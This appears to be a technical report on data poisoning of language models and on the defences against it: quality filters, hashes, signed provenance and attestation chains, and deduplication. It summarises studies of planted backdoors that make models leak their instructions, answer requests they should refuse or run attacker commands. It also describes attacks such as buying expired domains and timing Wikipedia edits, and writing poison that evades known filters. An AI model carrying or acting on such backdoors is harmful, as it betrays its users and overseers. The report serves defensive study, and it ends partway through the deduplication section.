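# Data provenance and poisoned-sample detection: how training-data checks work and where informed attackers get through

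## Data poisoning, training pipelines and what a filter has to catch

Data poisoning is the practice of planting or altering training examples, called poisoned samples, to change what a machine learning model does after training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are an obvious target because their developers copy trillions of words from the public web, where anybody can publish. Developers try to keep poisoned samples out by recording where their data came from, removing duplicates, dropping poor text and searching for anomalies. None of these checks measures intent, so an attacker who knows what a check does measure can try to write poison that passes it.

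### What attackers try to achieve

The attacker's crudest aim is to make the model write worse code or prose for everybody. This damage should show up in ordinary testing, so the developer has a chance to notice it before release.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input feature, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a rare string of characters or an everyday phrase. Researchers have built backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, answer requests it should refuse, or run a command on the user's computer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

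Other attackers want to change the factual claims or preferences a model expresses, which requires no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the topic. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models to favour one product over its rival and to get simple factual comparisons wrong. They observe that companies have a financial motive to make models favour their products.

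The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. The definition of success varies between experiments, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable.

### From a web page to a training set

Suppose an attacker leaves a comment under an online news article. Before the comment can affect a model, it has to get through several steps that the attacker does not control.

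Before a web page can become training data, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, must visit it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. Some developers also apply these requests retroactively. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of openly documented Swiss language models whose developers applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to pages that crawlers had saved in earlier years. This removed about 8% of their English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4% of their multilingual ones.

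An extraction tool then turns the page's code into plain text and discards menus, navigation links and other boilerplate. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that comments are generally in the page's own code and that most remain after extraction. Common Crawl misses advertisements that scripts load, because it saves pages before any scripts run.

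After extraction come the filters. A quality filter is a rule or a classifier that drops documents as poor training text. Graf and colleagues ran pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and these give a fair idea of the type:

- rules that drop pages from blocklisted sites, and pages with unusual lengths, heavy repetition or too many symbols;
- a language classifier that keeps a document only if it rates the text as English with a probability above 0.65;
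- a classifier that scores each document's quality and drops those below a threshold, which differs by topic.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Developers may add filters for other purposes. The Apertus team, for example, replaced e-mail addresses and bank account numbers with markers and removed the documents that looked most toxic. Inclusion probability is the chance that content an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set. Graf and colleagues put it at about 0.13% per sampled web page for planted comments. A later section examines this figure in detail.

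The documents that remain go into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, and its developers changed the mixture during training. For twenty widely used languages other than English, they kept the best-scoring third of web documents in the early stages and only the best tenth later. A poisoned page could therefore be included in an early stage but filtered out of a later one.

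Fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses far less data. Developers train the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training, often with a method called direct preference optimisation), and increasingly they add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The examples come from contractors, public datasets and other models. Zhang and colleagues consider this stage harder for an attacker to reach than pretraining, because companies often check fine-tuning data by hand, while a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. Souly and colleagues are less reassured, because contractors supply much of the data, an attacker could be among them, and researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of editing web pages.

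### A filter is a score and a threshold

Most automatic checks in this pipeline compute a score for each document and remove the document if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Apertus's toxicity filter is a simple example. For each of nine languages, the developers used a small neural network to compute a toxicity score from a numerical summary of each document, then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in that language.

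Two rates describe how well such a filter works against poison:

- true positive rate = poisoned samples removed ÷ all poisoned samples
- false positive rate = clean samples removed ÷ all clean samples

A stricter threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A filter is useful to the extent that the first exceeds the second. Removing 5% of documents at random would make both rates 5% and would not help the developer find poison. Apertus's toxicity filter is designed to remove 5% of documents. Nearly all web documents are free of poison, so its false positive rate as a poison filter is about 5%, however much poison it catches. Its true positive rate depends on whether the poison reads as toxic. For a polite false claim about printers, that rate could easily be below 5%.

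This result shows that a filter's true positive rate depends on the poisoned samples used to measure it. Attackers choose their own samples, and the filter may catch those at a different rate. The result is no criticism of the filter, which its developers built to remove abuse.

### What the attacker knows

How well the attacker can choose depends on what they know about the pipeline. It helps to separate three levels of knowledge, because results at one level are weak evidence about the others.

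Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with **no knowledge** of the model's design or the format of its later training, and no control over when in training the poison appears. Most figures on how little poison it takes to compromise a model come from experiments of this kind. These experiments also leave out the filters, because the researchers put the poison straight into the training corpus. The figures therefore count only documents that have already got in, and an attacker on the real web would have to plant more.

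Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filters on drafts and discard those that score badly. The attacker still has to guess whether the target company uses the same filters and where it sets its thresholds. Guessing is easier when the target develops open models, because those developers publish their sources and tools. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker would gain from this.

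An attacker who has full knowledge of the filter and its threshold can work out in advance whether a given sample will pass, and can keep revising it until it does. Security researchers prefer to judge a defence against this attacker because they think a defence should still work when its details leak.

An adaptive attacker knows some or all of the defence and designs poisoned samples to evade it. The term covers attackers with public tools as well as those with full knowledge, and in practice the difference between them can be small. For example, the Apertus team released its toxicity classifiers, data-preparation scripts and 5% rule, so anyone with enough computing power can reconstruct the thresholds. Attackers can't use this knowledge to affect the models already trained, but they could use it against any developer who later reuses the filter unchanged. Keeping the filter secret would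 make attacks harder, but it would also prevent the outside audits that open publication allows.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Before 2025, researchers usually measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Large models looked safer by this measure because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage of a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

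They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

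The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

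To look for the same pattern elsewhere, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

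For a defender this is a discouraging finding, because a growing corpus offers an attacker more places to plant poison and does not raise the number of documents needed. But the result has limits, several of which the paper sets out itself:

- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading systems.
- The pretraining backdoors were simple. Producing gibberish or switching language may be easier to learn than a behaviour that depends on context.
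- Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison.
- The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through.

An attack may also need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call (an unrequested use of an outside program) in a 4-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. There was also an upper limit, because when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger and became easy to catch.

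Adding clean data can also make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples, which had no visible effect by themselves. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor fired in 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger. The success of some other attacks does depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned, and the section on language models as reviewers covers one of them. A few hundred poisoned documents is a reasonable planning figure for a simple backdoor in pretraining, but the developer needs separate evidence for any other behaviour or stage of training.

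### Whether the poison outlasts later training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether fine-tuning on clean data removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data by training models from scratch. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

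Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested left a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor survived best. In some models it fired on every prompt that contained the trigger, and it persisted even when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens. The shifted beliefs also survived, as did the backdoor that made models repeat their private instructions. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models answer harmful requests, failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although their answers often broke down into nonsense. The team suggests that its models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, so the attack might still work on a stronger model.

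Two years later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a corpus with 0.1% poison, then turned each into a command-line agent using clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the small, medium and large models issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, respectively. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed the results for the largest model.

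The attack rarely worked with fewer poisoned documents. In a single training run with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the corpus), the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents, a tenth as many, were enough to make models produce gibberish. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. It still suggests that an attacker needs far more than 250 documents to make an agent reliably take a specific action, at least in models of this size.

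Larger models do not always retain more of the effects of poisoning after later training. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences between rival companies by about 19 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that shift to 2.6 points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, and to 7.4 points in their smallest. Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors and shifted beliefs under the same later training. They found larger models more vulnerable to the backdoor that repeats private instructions, but saw no clear effect of size for their other attacks.

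All these models are small by commercial standards, because pretraining is expensive. Developers could get around the cost by testing harmless poison in their own models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, urged developers to include dummy poison that teaches a benign mistake and then check whether the model learns it.

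Hernández-Cano and colleagues on the Apertus team planted false facts about Pokémon in their pretraining data, using 50 documents for each fact, written as fan pages, dialogues and dense paragraphs that repeated the claim. They also planted a backdoor meant to make the model answer English questions in German, using 50 conversations that each appeared twice. They added the poison only in the early stages of pretraining, so later training never reinforced it. The team published all the poisoned data along with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, so outside researchers can check whether the poison had a lasting effect.

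Evidence from smaller models suggests that the German backdoor should be weak or absent. The model was exposed to it 100 times, and 100 poisoned documents were too few to install a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The model then trained on trillions of clean tokens. If the backdoor nevertheless worked in the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be worrying, because it would mean that fewer poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a larger model. The developers added the poison to the training mixture themselves, so the test doesn't show whether it would have survived a crawl or an extraction tool.

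### The arithmetic of a rare target

Because poisoned documents are rare, even a good filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. In a corpus of one billion documents that contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 225 poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 10 million clean ones. Few real filters are this accurate on previously unseen poison.

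The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also removes 1% of the clean documents, about 10 million, so only about one in 44,000 removed documents is poisoned.

If the developer only wants to stop the attack, that is a good result. The 25 poisoned documents that get through are fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments described above, and losing 1% of a web corpus is minor compared with the 8% of English tokens that the Apertus team gave up to comply with robots.txt. But the loss may not fall evenly. Zhang and colleagues warn that broad rule-based filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups along with the bad text.

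The filter is close to useless for finding the poisoned documents, and so for learning that an attack took place and who was behind it. A full-time reviewer who spent one minute on each removed document would need more than 80 years to check them all. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million for half of the removed documents to be poisoned.

In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples that includes the same 250 poisoned ones, the same filter removes 225 poisoned examples and only about 98 clean ones. A reviewer could check all the removed examples in a day.

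An attacker can also respond to a filter by planting more documents. If N poisoned documents reach the filter, N × (1 − true positive rate) get past it. An attacker who expects the filter to catch nine in ten can plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. To let through no more than 100, the developer would then need a true positive rate of 96%, or 99.6% if the attacker planted 25,000. However, if the attacker plants large volumes of similar text, a moderator or a deduplication tool may catch it.

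Rewriting the samples may take less effort. If an attacker who fully knows the filter can write documents that all score just under the threshold, the true positive rate against that attacker is zero. All 250 documents stay in the corpus, and the filter still removes 10 million clean ones.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

People are already trying openly to poison models, but their attempts are easy to mistake for successes. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, offers website owners links to faulty data that they can hide in their pages for crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that an unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore leaves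 open how many sites will take part and whether developers can easily filter the material out, and does not report any damaged model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and credits such groups with one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can repeat a page that the system has just retrieved, so the episode does not show that any model learned the claim in training. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats a story from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages, may have learned it in training or just fetched it from the web. To tell which, a researcher would have to switch off the chatbot's web access, ask again, and compare the answer with that of a model whose training data never included those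 sites.

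## Recording where data came from, and what such records can prove

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who supplied it. Lineage is the record of every change to the data between its source and the training run. Filters check a document's text, while these records cover its history, so they can expose a swapped file even when it looks ordinary. However, a document that was poisoned from the start can still have complete and correct records.

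### Hashes and signatures

Most provenance systems rely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of every file, anyone who downloads a file later can recompute its hash and compare the two.

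This doesn't help if an attacker can replace the list as well as the file. To prevent that, the publisher can digitally sign the list with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. A signed manifest is a signed list that also includes statements about the data, such as who collected it and when. To connect the key to a real person or company, the reader usually has to trust a certificate authority, a third party that has checked who owns the key.

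### Buying the websites behind a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed why training data needs these checks. It began with image datasets that maintainers distribute as lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes and many are under copyright, so users have to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list.

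Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and by the time a user downloads the images, some of the websites have changed hands. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions but knows exactly which addresses the dataset contains.

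At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, which came out in 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

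The team then checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

To find out what such an attack could do, they trained an image-and-text model on their own copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the total. They chose images with suitable captions on domains that together cost no more than $1,000 to buy. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, the attack aimed to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and it worked more than 90% of the time.

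Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had actually done this. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match was a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. However, the team inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million LAION-400M domains that hosted at least one changed image, so a small attack could have escaped notice.

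### What a hash check costs

A hash check stops split-view poisoning. The maintainer records each image's hash when collecting it, and the user's download tool discards any image whose hash no longer matches. The check detects effectively 100% of images that an attacker swaps after the hash is recorded.

A strict hash check has a high false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize images or save them in a new format, and either changes the hash. A strict check would therefore have rejected about 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep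 more of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so the team doesn't regard this as a real defence.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

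These changes help only users who turn the check on. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

Hashes added late also reveal only changes made after the hashed copy was downloaded. The original image files of LAION-400M had not survived, so its hashes presumably describe a later download. The team had, however, compared later copies with numerical summaries of the original images, and found that 175 million images differed measurably by April 2022, five months after the release. Because no attack is known, the later copy is a reasonable reference, but it is weaker evidence than a hash from the day of collection.

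### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia offers its text to developers as periodic snapshots because it forbids them to crawl the live site. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But when Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could estimate when the snapshot would reach a particular article and edit it shortly before. Once captured, the edit would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverted it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

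"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the success rate of malicious Wikipedia edits from public records, without making any edits. Its predictions of when the snapshot would reach an article were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. Using these predictions and 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour, the paper estimates that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. For the other languages studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Editing limits and account bans would make a large attack much harder than these figures suggest, although an attacker could try the same article repeatedly.

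Even so, the inclusion probability is far higher than Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments, although their estimate also accounts for comments lost in crawling and filtering.

A hash check can't stop frontrunning, because it only works if the original hash was computed from a clean copy. In split-view poisoning, the maintainer saw the original image before the attacker replaced it. A frontrunning attacker gets the malicious edit into the Wikipedia snapshot before anyone computes a hash. Wikipedia then publishes a correct hash of the poisoned file, and every user who checks their download against it gets a match.

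Carlini and colleagues proposed giving moderators more time instead. If Wikipedia took its snapshot of the articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would no longer know when to edit. The team calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles, given that moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could wait a day before releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Moderators catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both proposals depend on moderators recognising malicious edits, and they may miss a small factual change on a rarely visited page.

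Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It is unclear whether Wikipedia has since changed its procedure. *AI Data Security* (2025), a set of recommendations by the US National Security Agency and other agencies, still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, but its account draws on the 2023 paper.

General web crawls are harder to protect than either kind of dataset because they have no earlier trusted copy of a page to compare against and no moderators whose corrections developers could wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a piece of information only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant it on many sites, which is harder but still possible.

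### Following the data through the pipeline

A hash on a download protects only that transfer. The developer then extracts text, filters it, removes duplicates and mixes sources, and each step produces new files with new hashes. A malicious employee or a compromised cloud provider could add poison at any of these steps. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs describe a system that records every step in a way outsiders can verify. They assume that the cloud provider, the website hosting the dataset and the model's developer might each be dishonest.

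Suppose a developer uses Atlas while filtering a corpus on rented computers:

1. Before filtering starts, the Atlas software hashes every input file. It compares the hashes with the known good values and checks the signatures.
2. The filter runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the computer's owner can't easily read or change. The processor also produces signed evidence of what software is running there.
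3. When filtering ends, Atlas hashes the output files and writes a record of the inputs, outputs, software and settings. It signs the record with a key from the trusted environment. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation.
4. Each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. This creates a chain that leads from the finished model back to the earliest recorded data.
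5. Atlas adds the attestation to a public log. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could discover the tampering.

Anyone checking the model can follow the chain backwards. They verify the signatures, confirm that the expected software ran at each step, and compare the files that left one step with those that entered the next. If the cloud provider had replaced the filtered corpus before training, the hashes wouldn't match.

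The attestation is necessary because the hash of a finished model can't show how the developer trained it. With some ordinary software, a suspicious user can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that this doesn't work for trained models, because nobody can reproduce them bit for bit. With Atlas, the checker therefore has to trust the processor's signed report. Atlas's design assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that whoever operates the log is trustworthy. It doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing.

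Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary measurements, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training. They base their security analysis on the design and report no attempts to break the prototype.

Pretraining a large model would be much harder to record. It involves many machines working together, which Atlas didn't yet support, and runs mostly on graphics processors and other accelerators, for which hardware attestation was still incomplete. The prototype shows that the overhead of keeping this kind of record is manageable for a small fine-tuning job, but the overhead for a frontier model remains unknown.

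### Unaltered, authentic or harmless

A developer who calls a dataset "verified" could be making any of three claims:

- The file is unaltered (integrity).
- The source is who it says it is (origin).
- The content is harmless.

A hash can show that data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. A signature can show where the data came from, provided that the key belongs to the right person and nobody has stolen it. Neither can show that the data is harmless, because neither measures what the data will do to a model.

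Even a valid proof of origin may show less than it seems to. When Carlini and colleagues took over the expired domains, they obtained valid certificates for encrypted connections. The certificates correctly showed that the researchers controlled the domains, but gave visitors no reason to suspect that someone else had owned them when the dataset's maintainers collected the images.

Three examples show what happens when the records are in perfect order and the content is still a problem.

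If a contractor signs a delivery of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which are already poisoned, every later check will succeed. Atlas would produce a flawless chain from the finished model back to the poisoned file. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that future versions could also record measurements of a model's resistance to backdoors. Such a record would prove that someone ran a test and got a certain result, but the test might have missed the backdoor.

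Once somebody discovers the poison, the company can use the signature to identify the contractor who supplied it, and can look up every model trained on it. Without such records, a clean-up may never be complete. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Many image generators were derived from that dataset, and nobody could list them all. A contractor who has to sign each delivery also has more to lose than an anonymous person on the web.

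When a developer downloads an article from a respected newspaper's website, the provenance record can correctly name the domain, but the page may also include comments from strangers, which will probably remain after the text is extracted. Trusting the domain therefore means trusting everyone who can write on it. Similarly, an authentic Wikipedia snapshot can contain an edit from an account created that morning.

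More detailed records would help. Wikipedia keeps a history of every edit, so a developer could see which account added a sentence and when. For a comment under a news article, a developer may have only a username.

Some developers use language models to rephrase web pages as cleaner training text. The new text has a new hash, and the original author's signature no longer applies to it. Unless the developer recorded the rewriting, the text appears to come from the developer's own model, and the link to the web page is lost.

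A developer can keep the link between rewritten text and its sources by logging the rewriting like any other step. But if the model combined several pages, the log shows which pages it used, not which one a given claim came from. A false claim can pass into the new text in different words. The rewriting model also becomes a source, and it could have been trained on poisoned data, so a full record would have to include its lineage. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that existing attestation frameworks can't represent histories of this kind, where one file descends from several others and the work crosses between organisations.

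In all three examples, the attacker did not need to forge anything. An adaptive attacker who faces hashes and signatures can contribute the poison before the developer collects the data. This is still harder than buying an expired domain, because the buyer in 2023 knew exactly which addresses were in the dataset, while an attacker who acts before collection must guess which pages the developer will collect and keep. Provenance also allows a developer to limit how much training data any one source contributes, a defence covered in a later section.

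### Guidance and law

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on AI data security in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (22 May 2025). It wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their operations.

The guidance recommends that organisations keep a signed log of changes to their data that nobody can alter unnoticed, and that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. Maintainers should publish hashes, and users should discard files that don't match them. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and stop if verification fails.

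NSA and its partners acknowledge that a signed history doesn't establish whether content is true, and that a web crawl has no original version to hash. They advise organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until there is a better basis for trust. Few organisations could vet a crawl of billions of pages, so this advice, taken literally, would keep most of them from pretraining a language model. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest supplier could certify a dataset with many poisoned samples that nobody has found yet.

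Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data may do little to weaken a backdoor. One of the guidance's recommendations, adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, therefore looks doubtful.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning. It aims to give researchers and developers a common vocabulary for these attacks and for ways to mitigate them. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

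Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission confirmed that the duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

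Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison their training data. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment or policing and those that serve as safety components in regulated products.

This provision doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the sector-specific laws in Annex I, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amended Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI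 Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Neither provision guarantees the kind of record that Atlas produces. A public summary can list the large sources a company used, but it won't identify 250 poisoned documents among billions. The provider of a high-risk system must guard against poisoning, but may have built the system on another company's model without seeing the pretraining data.

### What developers are known to do

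Public evidence about current practice comes mostly from open projects. The Apertus team's scripts, for example, at least let outsiders retrace how it built its corpus. Cesarano and Monperrus describe two available tools for tracking dataset versions, DVC and lakeFS, but find that current software records the lineage of AI systems only partially. Spoczynski and colleagues report that SLSA, a framework for documenting how developers build software, is beginning to see some use in fine-tuning.

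The companies behind the leading commercial models have published much less, and not enough for an outsider to tell whether they hash every document they collect, require signatures from their data contractors, or attest each step of pretraining. They may keep detailed logs internally, but a customer who wanted to know whether a particular website or contractor contributed to a model would usually have to rely on the company's answer.

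## Removing duplicate documents

Deduplication needs only the text, so it can be used on the many web pages that lack provenance records. It matters for poisoning because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. An attacker who wants a model to repeat a claim therefore has a reason to post it widely, and the easiest way is to paste the same words each time.

### Why developers remove duplicates

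Developers adopted deduplication for reasons unrelated to attackers. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found duplicates in all four standard datasets they examined. In C4, a cleaned web corpus of 360 million documents, one 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times.

The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without its duplicates, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model wrote were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from C4. Deduplication cut this to between 0.14% and 0.19%. It also shrank the datasets by up to 19%, which saved computing time. Testing became fairer too, because 4.6% of the C4 documents set aside for testing had a near-copy in the training data before deduplication.

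Another of the team's tests shows what an attacker could gain by repeating a document. When the researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, its continuation was nearly identical to the original in more than 40% of cases.

### Comparing whole documents

The simplest method computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this step alone removed about two thirds of the documents collected for Dolma 3, the dataset built for the Olmo 3 models. Copies with a different date or headline have different hashes, so they remain.

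To find near-copies, developers usually measure Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of short word sequences that two documents share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two documents combined. J is 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents that share no sequences.

A corpus of a billion documents contains about 500 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A technique called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used it to build an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, in these steps:

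1. List the distinct five-word sequences in each document.
2. Turn each sequence into a number with a hash function and keep only the smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the documents agree only if it comes from one they share.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions and arrange the results in 14 bands of 8 numbers.
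4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one band.
5. Put documents that match, directly or through other documents, into one cluster. Keep one document from each cluster at random.

With r numbers per band and b bands, all the numbers in a given band match with probability J^r. The chance that at least one band matches is therefore:

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

For FineWeb, r is 8 and b is 14. When J is 0.75, any given band matches with a probability of about 0.10, and the chance that at least one of the 14 bands matches is 77%. When J is 0.5, the chance of at least one match is 5%.

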